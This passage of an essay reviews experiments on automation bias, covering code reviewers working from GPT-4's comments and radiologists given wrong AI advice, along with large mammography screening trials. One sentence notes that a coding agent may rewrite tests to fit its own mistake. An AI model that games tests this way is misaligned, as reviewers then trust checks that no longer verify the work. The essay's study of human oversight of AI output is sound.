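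In a third of the reviews, the developer worked alone. In another third, the developer started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, change or delete its comments. For the remaining third, the researchers imitated a perfect AI reviewer by writing a review that pointed out every planted issue and nothing else, having ChatGPT rephrase it, and presenting it as machine-generated.

| | Alone | With GPT-4's review | With the complete review |
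|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| All issues reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Minutes spent, average | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Reviewer's confidence out of 5, average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, yet the developers who started from them ended up with no more than those who worked alone. If a person and a machine read the code independently and the final review includes everything that either of them finds, the expected result is

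0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.71

GPT-4 alone found 42% of the issues. If the developers had found half of the remaining 58%, the combined total would have been 71%, but the observed total was 50%. Assuming that the developers kept GPT-4's correct points, they added only about 8 percentage points, or one in seven of the issues it had missed.

The calculation is rough because it combines an average (42%) with medians (50%) and assumes that a person is just as likely to find the issues GPT-4 missed as the ones it caught. Some issues are probably easy for both. In the extreme case, developers working alone would have found everything that GPT-4 found, and the expected result would be 50% even if its comments had no influence on them. The gap between 71% and 50% therefore doesn't prove that GPT-4's review made people search less.

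The locations of the developers' comments are better evidence. Developers who started from a machine's review mostly stayed near the lines it had marked, while those working alone commented on a wider range of lines and differed more from one another. This looks like the errors of omission that people make with other automated aids. In one program, a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16. GPT-4 missed the error, so a developer who only checked its comments would have missed it too.

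The developers also accepted most of GPT-4's points. They kept an average of 89% according to the paper, although the average counts (7.1 kept out of 8.8) suggest about 81%. Many of these points were valid but minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of issues from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and the additional ones GPT-4 found an average of 1.6. The extra length of the reviews therefore came mostly from minor issues, which someone then has to deal with.

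The machine's review didn't save time either. Reviews that started from one took longer on average, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even with the complete review, the developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. The complete review contained only good advice, so that condition can't show whether they would have caught bad advice. Experiments with radiologists have tested that directly.

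Each condition had only 24 reviews, and Tufano and colleagues call for others to repeat the experiment. In their regression, GPT-4's review had practically no effect on the chance of reporting a planted issue, but the margin of error is wide. If developers find 50% alone, the true figure with GPT-4's help could be from about a third to two thirds. Most of the planted issues concerned matters such as structure, duplication and documentation, so the 50% isn't a detection rate for bugs alone.

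GPT-4 is now a very old model, and the best AI reviewer in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging. Suppose a machine finds 80% of the defects. A person who reads independently and finds half of the rest would raise the total to 90%, while one who finds only one in seven of the rest would raise it to 83%. Both totals are much better than the 50% with GPT-4, but the second reviewer adds only three percentage points, so a company could not rely on that person to catch what the machine misses. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the machine's comments only after the person has finished reviewing.

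Earlier comments aren't always harmful. In an experiment by Spadini and colleagues that the paper describes, 85 people reviewed code with or without existing review comments, and the comments helped them find certain kinds of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. Apparently, a comment can remind a reviewer to look for similar problems, but it can also lead them to think the search is finished.

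### Telling reviewers that a machine wrote the code

Reviewers might compensate for all this by reading machine-written code more carefully. To test this, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organizations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool and gave the prompt. Only some participants saw the label on a given passage, so any difference came from what they believed about the code, not the code itself.

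People looked at labeled passages for longer. The difference was negligible for very short passages, about 5 seconds (33%) for a six-line passage with complicated conditions, and 15 seconds (60%) for a 25-line passage. Many participants said they had read more thoroughly, but their eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length as before, which the researchers take to mean that they had not.

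The length of eye movements is an indirect measure of thoroughness, and the extra seconds may have helped participants find faults. In an earlier study that Khojah and colleagues cite, people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, though they may have looked longer because they had already spotted something. Khojah and colleagues' own experiment can't show whether the extra time helped, because they didn't measure how many of the faults they had planted in the files were found. They also told participants that they wouldn't assess their performance.

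Fourteen participants used the prompt, which restores a little of the intent that is usually lost when an agent writes code. Some treated it as a requirement and repeatedly checked the code against it. Others read it first to learn what the code was for. Both approaches are sensible, but neither would reveal a problem the prompt doesn't mention, such as the resent refund requests.

An experiment by Bertram and colleagues (2020) found a different response. As Khojah and colleagues describe it, reviewers who believed that a machine had written a patch shifted their gaze from the code to the tests. Focusing on the tests works if they are sound, but it is a poor strategy when an agent may have rewritten them to fit its own mistake, unless the reviewer examines what they check.

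Both experiments depend on a contrast between machine-written code and other code. At a company where agents write most of the code, nearly every passage would deserve the label, and it seems doubtful that people would keep spending 60% more time on each one.

### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments measured how often people find defects when reviewing code that an agent actually wrote. The closest is *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which observed developers in 14 coding sessions with an AI assistant. Only two caught security problems that nobody had pointed out. One noticed at once that the code for updating a profile trusted the user ID in the submitted form, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were further security concerns, and it named some. The remaining 12 either didn't review for security or were satisfied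 with code that still had vulnerabilities. The result is worrying, but it combines people who didn't look for vulnerabilities with people who looked and missed some, and the participants were producing code with the assistant instead of reviewing a finished pull request. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) also used a real assistant, GitHub Copilot, but its 37 participants were fixing bugs.

The existing detection rates come from unusual conditions, most of which probably make reviewers look better than they are. Defects were far more common than in ordinary work. The small change in the experiment by Baum and colleagues had one defect for every ten lines, and a participant said they rarely saw code that bad. Given the low-prevalence effect, the same reviewers would probably do worse at work. The participants had also volunteered, so they were likely more motivated than average. Small programs, such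 as a tic-tac-toe game, also leave out many of the faults that are hardest to see, such as those that arise when payment software elsewhere in the company resends requests.

Other conditions made the task harder than usual. Most participants had never seen the code, couldn't ask its author anything, and in some experiments could see only the change itself. A reviewer who has worked on the refund system for years might know about the resending without looking it up. Engineers who let agents do the work may gradually lose this advantage, because they no longer spend their days working in the system. The planted defects all stand in for accidental mistakes, so the experiments don't test whether reviewers can catch a defect that its author has deliberately hidden.

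The experiments also don't compare people who still program with people who have stopped. In some of them, how often participants programmed had no significant relationship with how many defects they found. In the study by Baum and colleagues, the correlation was 0.07. But 47 of the 50 participants in that study programmed at least weekly, and 96% of those in the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues programmed daily. The data therefore provide some evidence about programming daily rather than weekly, but hardly any about not programming at all.

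How often people review code may matter more. In the 2021 experiment, participants who reviewed more often were more likely to find the vulnerability, and Baum and colleagues found a weak correlation in the same direction (0.20). The 2022 experiment found no significant relationship. If practice at reviewing helps, engineers who have stopped writing code but review it every day may keep some of the skill they need.

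One other result suggests the opposite. In 2021, people who said they actively thought about vulnerabilities while writing code were more likely to find one while reviewing, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants. Braz and colleagues found the same for the exposed log in 2022, but for MD5 the link appeared only without those adjustments. In both experiments, thinking about vulnerabilities while reviewing also went with better detection in some simple comparisons, but the link was no longer significant after adjustment. Both habits were self-reported, and they probably go together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Still, programmers plausibly learn what can go wrong partly by having to prevent it in their own code, and someone who only approves an agent's work gets less of that practice.

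## Experiments that give radiologists wrong computer advice

The developers who started from a complete and correct machine review never had to deal with bad advice, but radiologists have in experiments called reader studies. In these studies, clinicians interpret a fixed set of images for which the researchers already know the correct answers. For a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, the answer comes from a biopsy or from later screening that found no cancer.

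In a clinic, it is hard to tell whether wrong advice caused a mistake. If the software and the radiologist both miss a tumor, the software may have misled the radiologist, or the tumor may have been too faint for either to detect. A well-designed reader study can separate these explanations because people read the same image with and without the advice. When the same person does both, researchers leave several weeks between the readings so that the person forgets the case. Researchers can also choose images on which the software failed, or make up the wrong advice themselves, so they have far more errors to study than a clinic would produce in the same time.

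### Cancers that the software did not mark

An early British trial with 50 mammogram readers found that computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious places on an image, made no significant difference to their average performance. But CAD had missed only about 16 cancers among the trial's 180 cases, too few to show how people behave when it fails. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore tested 20 of those readers on 60 new cases, which included 30 cancers, 20 of which CAD had missed. The readers saw CAD's marks and decided which women to recall for further tests. They recalled only 52% of the women with cancer.

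The cases might simply have been hard, so the researchers had 19 other readers examine them without CAD. That group recalled 68%.

| What CAD did | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |

The difference is largest for the cancers with no marks, but CAD may not explain all of it. The two groups were different people, and the researchers could not assign them at random. The group with CAD also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women, so its members may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance explains the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers, and also 9 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers, about 16 points remain. Fewer remain if the correct marks helped the group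 with CAD, because the marks would have hidden some of its reluctance.

The readers had some reason to find an unmarked image reassuring. Judging by the ranges that Alberdi and colleagues report, between 8% and 25% of the unmarked cases in each set of the earlier trial were cancers. In the new set, a third were, and nobody had told the readers about the change. Of the ten who later filled in a questionnaire, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because there were fewer distracting ones.

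A more recent experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), avoided the problem of comparing different people by testing the same readers twice. Ten readers from the British screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median detection rate fell from 71% (ten cancers) to 39% (between five and six).

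AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, in eye-tracking on those cancers, the readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. They were searching a little less actively with the AI, but a 6% drop seems small compared with how many more cancers they missed. Some readers probably looked at the right place and decided it was harmless.

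Alberdi and colleagues suspected the same thing, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) provides better evidence for it. Three breast radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and read them again with AI six weeks later. With AI they missed 39 cancers that they had caught without it, and caught 16 that they had missed without it. When individual readers changed a case from "suspicious" to "clear", they had usually rated it in the middle of the scale the first time. They were also more likely to drop subtle signs than the small calcium deposits that show up clearly.

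In that experiment, the detection rate fell from 81% to 75%, but the share of healthy women correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%. Both changes are consistent with readers needing stronger evidence before recalling a woman. The AI was set to match radiologists in ordinary screening, who recall few women, and it seems to have moved the readers toward that standard. The readers therefore missed more cancers partly because of the same caution that reduced false alarms, a tradeoff that may be worthwhile when cancer is rare. The original screeners had caught 61% of the same cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women, so the test itself had made people much more willing to recall women.

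An explicit all-clear may be more persuasive than the absence of a mark. In laboratory experiments reported in *The message matters*, participants missed more cancers when a message advised against recall. They relied on the computer more when it gave a message on every image than when it flagged only suspected cancers. An AI reviewer that ends each clean report with "no issues found" is closer to the system that gave a message on every image.

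### Wrong verdicts and false marks

In the best-known of these experiments, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from clearly harmless to very probably cancer. The researchers made up a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

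Eleven of the radiologists had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, another 11 for 13 months, and five for almost 11 years. With correct advice, the three groups rated 79.7%, 81.3% and 82.3% of the mammograms correctly. With wrong advice, they rated 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% correctly. Each radiologist saw 12 mammograms with wrong advice and rated roughly two of them correctly in the first group, three in the second, and five or six in the third.

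When the advice was correct, beginners performed about the same as people with a decade of experience. A manager who saw only those results could not have told which radiologists could do well without the computer. A software company whose agents are usually right could have the same problem judging its code reviewers.

But the experiment doesn't show how much the wrong advice reduced accuracy, because nobody read the mammograms without advice. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the researchers acknowledged this limitation. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the least experienced group would have rated 55% of the mammograms correctly on their own. Correct advice would then have added 25 percentage points and wrong advice would have removed 35, so only 35 points of the 60-point gap would be harm from wrong advice. If the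 12 mammograms were harder than the others, part of the gap would have appeared even without any advice.

Another limitation is the large number of errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) also points this out, and adds that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The least experienced group would rate about 62% of cases correctly if 30% of suggestions were wrong, and about 78% if 2% were wrong, even if each wrong suggestion was just as likely to mislead them. But people who see 12 errors in 40 cases have a good chance of noticing that something is off. A radiologist who had seen hundreds of correct suggestions in a row might be even less prepared for a wrong one.

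Two experiments from 2026 address some of these problems. For *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 15 fictional cases, one with a sensible AI estimate of the cancer risk and one with a badly wrong estimate. Each of 20 trainee radiologists saw one version of each case, so the difficulty of the cases can't explain the difference in results between sensible and wrong estimates. Trainees in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with sensible estimates and 45.3% of cases with wrong ones. Trainees in their last two years, all of whom had completed a placement in breast imaging, did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases.

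In the second experiment, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone and later with AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Readers who saw the shifted rating first followed it in 36% of cases. Giving their own rating before seeing the AI's did little to protect the others, who abandoned a correct answer for the wrong one in 34% of cases.

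The most experienced readers still followed 30% of the shifted ratings they saw first, compared with 42% for the least experienced. There were only two people in each group, so the difference is uncertain. But experienced people may well be better at resisting advice like that in the trainee experiment, which was off by at least 33 percentage points, than advice that is wrong by one category. A coding agent's mistakes can also be obvious or subtle. An engineer who knows the payment system might reject a refund function that never checks the order number but approve one that doesn't handle repeated requests.

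Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested radiologists with real errors made by commercial software. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, in 20 scans. They read each scan with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software had mistakenly marked a harmless blood vessel. The three least experienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 judgments of those vessels without the marks, but in only seven with them. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan nine times without the marks and 21 times with them. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 judgments both with and without the marks.

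The software also raised the beginners' detection rate for real aneurysms from 69% to 100%, and all three groups read faster with it. Many readers trusted that the software rarely missed an aneurysm. The experiment focused on false marks, so it can't show whether this trust would have led them to overlook aneurysms it failed to mark.

Legal concerns, as well as ability, can affect what a reader does with a false mark. Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up on the software's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted them. A code reviewer might likewise demand a pointless change because the AI reviewer's warning will still be on record if something breaks.

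Wrong advice can do harm even when a tool helps a lot overall. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), 13 physicians searched 750 ultrasound images for abnormalities, with and without software from a company to which some of the researchers belong. The software raised the physicians' detection rate from 54% to 89% and reduced their false alarms, but they went along with 70% of the software's misses and 76% of its false alarms.

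The software's mistakes explain only part of the 70%, because the physicians missed 46% of the abnormalities by themselves, and the ones that the software missed were probably harder than average. The 76% is stronger evidence that wrong advice misled the physicians, because on their own they raised false alarms on only 19% of the normal images. Even if the images that the software wrongly flagged looked unusually suspicious, it is hard to believe that three quarters of the physicians would have raised false alarms on them without its advice.

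### Second readers who distrusted the machine

An experiment in Strasbourg seemed to produce the opposite result. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) imitated screening programs in which two people read every mammogram. The first reader was either a radiologist or a commercial AI system. Four other radiologists then saw the first reader's marks and could accept them, reject them or add their own. For a random half of the cases, they learned whether a person or the AI had made the marks.

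When the first opinion was wrong, the second readers had about twice the odds of overturning it if it came from the AI. They also corrected errors more often when they knew who the first reader was (19.1% of cases) than when they didn't (13.6%). These percentages appear to be shares of all cases, including those with nothing to correct, because the second readers' decisions about individual breasts corrected nearly half of the first readers' errors.

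| First reader's opinion | Second reader agreed | Second reader changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly reported cancer | 303 | 13 |
| Missed a cancer | 32 | 20 |
| Raised a false alarm | 201 | 193 |
| Correctly found nothing | 943 | 55 |

Of the second readers' 213 corrections, 193 rejected false alarms and 20 caught cancers that the first reader had missed. The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had found. In all 13 cases the first reader was the AI rather than a colleague, so the second readers' distrust of the AI led them to miss some of the cancers it had caught.

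Sossavi and colleagues suggest that second readers were skeptical of the AI because they knew it raised many false alarms. They had received a summary of its accuracy and typical mistakes beforehand, unlike the readers in the 2004 experiment, who had no warning that CAD's record had worsened. But the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Second readers rejected 63% of its marks on large, harmless calcium deposits and only 21% of those on harmless lumps. If the radiologists' false alarms were mostly of a kind that is harder to spot, second readers would have corrected them less often even if they had trusted the AI and the radiologists equally.

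Despite the extra scrutiny, the final decision was correct in 80.8% of cases when the AI read first, compared with 85.0% when a radiologist did. At the chosen setting, the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists.

### Which of these mistakes resembles a faulty pull request

When the software marks something harmless, the radiologist can look at the marked spot and, with enough knowledge, recognize it as, for example, a loop in a blood vessel. When the software fails to mark an abnormality, the radiologist can find it only by searching the whole image as if the software had not been there. Among the ten British readers, the AI's missing marks nearly halved the detection rate, while on the 14 healthy cases with false marks, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. The marks came with scores, and a low score may have reassured readers about spots that would otherwise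 have worried them. In one healthy case with scores of 10% and 35%, the number of readers who reported a suspicious spot fell from six of ten to two.

False marks can also make readers miss real cancers by drawing their attention elsewhere. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes this effect and reports that people more often mistook a cancer for a harmless lump when the computer had marked the wrong place. This may partly explain why readers in the 2004 experiment did worse on cancers where CAD had marked only other places.

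An agent's confident but faulty pull request is mostly like a missing mark. The agent says the refund feature is finished and the tests pass, but nothing draws attention to the line where a check should be. If the AI reviewer also finds nothing, the human reviewer has in effect received two all-clears. A false mark is like an AI reviewer's report of a bug that doesn't exist. Such reports waste time and may lead to unnecessary changes, but they at least direct the reviewer to a specific line.

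The Strasbourg result is therefore less encouraging for code than it seems, because it mainly shows that skeptical experts can reject false alarms. Engineers may be equally skeptical of an agent, but when it misses a defect, they have no warning to reject and would have to search the code without knowing what to look for. The experiments on missing marks are closer to that situation, although their numbers don't apply to code. Half of the cases in the 2004 and 2024 experiments were cancers, while serious defects are much rarer in most code, so an agent's all-clear is usually right and a reviewer has more reason to believe it.

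### Why experience helps, and where it doesn't

Experienced readers can be just as impressed by the software as beginners are and still resist a false mark, because they have better evidence of their own. One can treat the software's mark and the reader's own look as two pieces of evidence that change the odds of an aneurysm:

odds afterwards = odds before × effect of the mark × effect of the reader's own look

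An experienced reader and a beginner can both reason sensibly and still reach different conclusions about the same mark. Suppose that the odds of an aneurysm start at 1 to 4 and that both readers think a mark multiplies those odds by 10 (invented numbers again). The experienced reader recognizes the spot as a normal vessel, which divides the odds by 50. That gives ¼ × 10 × 1/50 = 0.05, or a probability of about 5%. The beginner also thinks the vessel looks normal but knows that a beginner's impressions are unreliable, so they divide the odds by only 3. The beginner ends up at 45% and orders another scan.

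The beginners in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues seem to have reasoned this way. They rated the supposed AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Given those ratings, it made sense for them to trust the AI, except when it was wrong. In the experiment with fictional cases, the late-stage trainees could tell bad risk estimates from sensible ones. Their median confidence was five out of five for the sensible estimates and one for the bad ones. Among the early-stage trainees, it dropped only from four to three.

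This explanation also accounts for the cases where experience didn't help. When the software doesn't mark a cancer, a reader who never looks at the right place has no evidence that it missed something, however good their judgment. The late-stage trainees resisted false reassurance when a cancer came with a low risk estimate, but they were reading written descriptions that already listed the findings. The ten British readers had to find the cancers themselves, and their performance fell steeply despite a median of 14 years' experience. The experiments were very different, and one had only ten late-stage trainees, but comparing them suggests that experience protects people better when they judge a finding than when they have to search for one.

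The equivalent for an engineer would be never opening the file that contains a line they would immediately recognize as dangerous. Experience could still help the engineer choose which file to open. Someone who has traced a double payment to a resent request knows to look for a check for resent requests, even if neither the agent nor the AI reviewer mentions one.

The radiologists in these studies gained their experience by interpreting images. Checking the software also requires them to interpret images, so each check gives them more practice. Engineers who learned to recognize dangerous lines by writing code may not get the same benefit from approving an agent's work. They could gradually become more like the beginners in these studies, who did as well as anyone when the advice was correct.

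## Computer-aided detection in routine cancer screening

Reader studies can show how wrong advice affects radiologists, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs to know whether patients do better when radiologists use it every day. That depends as much on the software's correct marks as on its mistakes. Radiologists have used CAD in routine breast screening since the late 1990s. The first generation brought no measurable gain in accuracy in American practice, but later AI systems have done much better.

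### The first generation

American regulators approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, then raised its payment for CAD, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. The early evidence for CAD came from laboratory studies of selected mammograms.

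One such study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, shows how promising the results could look even when CAD hardly helped radiologists tell which women had cancer. Nineteen radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 mammograms that earlier readers had passed as normal before a cancer came to light. With CAD, the radiologists recalled 42% of the women with cancer, up from 32% without it, but they also recalled 24% of the healthy women, up from 17%. When all the readings are pooled as if they came from one reader, d′, which measures how well the radiologists told the two groups apart, was 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it, so the main change was that they had become more willing to recall women.

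Fenton and colleagues (2007) then studied ordinary practice, using 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced CAD during the study. At those seven, the share of cancers detected rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could easily be chance because only 156 of the cancers occurred in the period with CAD. The share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies increased by about a fifth. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a 2011 follow-up that also found more recalls and no gain in detection.

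These radiologists were new to CAD and mostly read film, which might have affected their results. Lehman and colleagues therefore studied 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, about four fifths of them with CAD. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They correctly cleared about 91% of healthy women either way. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results.

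The most worrying result concerns 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. They detected 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Because the same people did both, differences in skill can't explain the gap, though they might in the 2004 British experiment. But the radiologists used CAD at some sites and not at others, so their patients may have differed. They also read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's average of five per 1,000 mammograms. The gap would then amount to about 15 cancers. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result. Their data are strong evidence that CAD didn't help and weaker evidence that it did harm.

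Part of the trouble was the number of false marks. Even on the most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues consider, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. If each took five seconds to dismiss (an invented figure), a radiologist would spend three to six hours on false marks to find that cancer. Radiologists may well have learned to ignore the marks. That would explain why the extra false alarms that Fenton and colleagues found had disappeared in the later data, though the switch from film to digital images may also have contributed.

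The English trial CADET II seems to contradict all this. In England two people normally read each mammogram, and the trial tested whether one person with CAD could do as well. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert et al., 2008) reports that the trial included 31,057 women, most of whose mammograms were read both ways. Of 227 cancers, two readers found 199 and one reader with CAD found 198. One reader with CAD recalled slightly more women than two readers did, 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

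CADET II had no group in which one person read without CAD, so it can't show how much the software contributed. A second reader may not add much. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or about 13 among the roughly 29,000 women whose mammograms went through both procedures. CAD may have replaced the second reader successfully partly because the second reader was finding few extra cancers.

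### Using AI to decide how many people look

Engineers had to specify by hand which shapes, sizes and textures the older software should look for. The newer systems learn these features from examples, as Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. The training and test data for the system in the Swedish trial MASAI included earlier mammograms with visible cancers that no radiologist had detected.

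MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without it, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second could see the first one's opinion. In the other group, the AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. The AI also marked suspicious places on mammograms that scored 8 or more, but the radiologists turned these marks on only after reading the images without them.

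Lång and colleagues give the results by score for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group.

| AI score | Radiologists reading | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Sorting the mammograms changed the radiologists' task. They found cancer in one in 14 of the women with the highest scores, so in that group they were no longer searching for something very rare. Lång and colleagues deliberately used the bias that worries psychologists. They wanted the scores to make radiologists readier to recall women with high scores and slower to recall women with low ones. But a radiologist now reads about 5,000 low-scoring mammograms to find one cancer, having already seen the AI's low score for each. Given the research on rare targets and false reassurance, that radiologist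 is probably a weak check on the AI's misses.

The procedure as a whole worked well. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, in groups of almost equal size. With AI, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings and recalled 772 healthy women, compared with 765 without it. They also frequently overruled the AI. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the AI was obviously wrong, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

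Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more doesn't prove that radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Allowing for chance, the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, within the trial's limit of 20% higher. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

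These rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer afterwards. Presumably some of the other 65 would have been found at a later screening, and some might never have appeared. The trial is strong evidence that halving the reading did not cause more cancers to be missed, but weaker evidence that AI prevented many interval cancers.

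In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, radiologists saw the AI's opinion later. Two radiologists and an AI system examined the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists met to decide whether to recall the woman, and they saw the AI's findings only at that meeting. Because all three had assessed every woman, the researchers could compare combinations of them. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist and the AI found 261, the AI alone found 246, and all three found 269. Replacing one radiologist with the AI also reduced false alarms, according to AuntMinnie.

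The radiologists gave their answers without having seen the AI's, so these figures suggest how much an independent human reader contributes. The two radiologists and the AI together found 23 cancers that the AI alone did not, and the AI with just one radiologist found 15 of those. Nobody counted the cancers that all three missed, so 15 of 23 isn't a detection rate. Still, it contrasts with the result for developers who started from GPT-4's code review, who seem to have found only about one in seven of the issues it had missed.

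The German study PRAIM followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and they could choose whether to use the AI. When the AI classified a mammogram as normal with high confidence, the radiologist saw that label before reading it. When it classified one as suspicious with high confidence, it showed a warning and the location of the suspicious area only if the radiologist had first judged the mammogram to be normal. It gave no label or warning for the remaining mammograms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* calls the warning a "safety net".

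In PRAIM, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, 17.6% more than without it, and recalled slightly fewer women, according to a summary in *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*. The study did not assign women at random, and radiologists may have used the AI more readily on some kinds of mammogram than on others. Its result is therefore less certain than MASAI's, although it comes from many more sites and radiologists.

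### Reversing the order of the images

Better software might not help much if radiologists grow tired. In English breast screening, two readers usually go through a batch of mammograms in the same order, so if their attention fades, both are most likely to miss cancers in the same women. The CO-OPS trial, which Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues published in 2016, tested whether having the second reader reverse the order would help. Among almost 1.2 million women, readers found cancer in 0.88% when the second reader reversed the order and in 0.87% when both used the same order, a difference that chance could easily explain.

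The trial shows that reversing the order isn't worth the trouble, but it is weaker evidence on whether readers tire. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each reader misses 20% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 40% in the second, and that the two readers' misses are independent. If they read in the same order, both miss the same 4% of cancers in the first half and 16% in the second, or 10% on average. If they read in opposite orders, both miss the same 8% throughout. Even with this steep decline, reversing the order would raise the detection rate only from 90% to 92%, or about 115 extra cancers among the 5,200 or so in each group. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size.

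Still, the result fits the laboratory research on signals that stay visible, since a mammogram remains on the screen until the reader moves on.

### Why clinics get better results than the laboratory

MASAI measured how well radiologists and AI did together, whereas the experiments in which wrong advice made radiologists miss cancers concentrated on cases where the AI was wrong. The findings are compatible because a radiologist can become much worse at catching the AI's misses while the overall result improves.

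Suppose that a reader working alone finds 80% of the cancers that the software would mark and 60% of those it would miss. With the software, the reader finds 90% of the marked cancers but only 30% of the others. If the software marks 90% of cancers, then:

Alone: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 78%

With software: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%

If the software marks only 60% of cancers, the reader finds 72% alone and 66% with it. The reader relies on the software equally in both cases, so the change from a loss to a gain comes only from the software's quality. Something like this may have happened between the first generation of CAD and the current one, and it could happen as AI reviewers of code improve.

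The software also interrupts radiologists less than it used to. In MASAI, the AI was set to offer marks on only about 30% of mammograms, whereas the older software made two to four false marks per woman. A radiologist can take a mark seriously if most mammograms don't have one.

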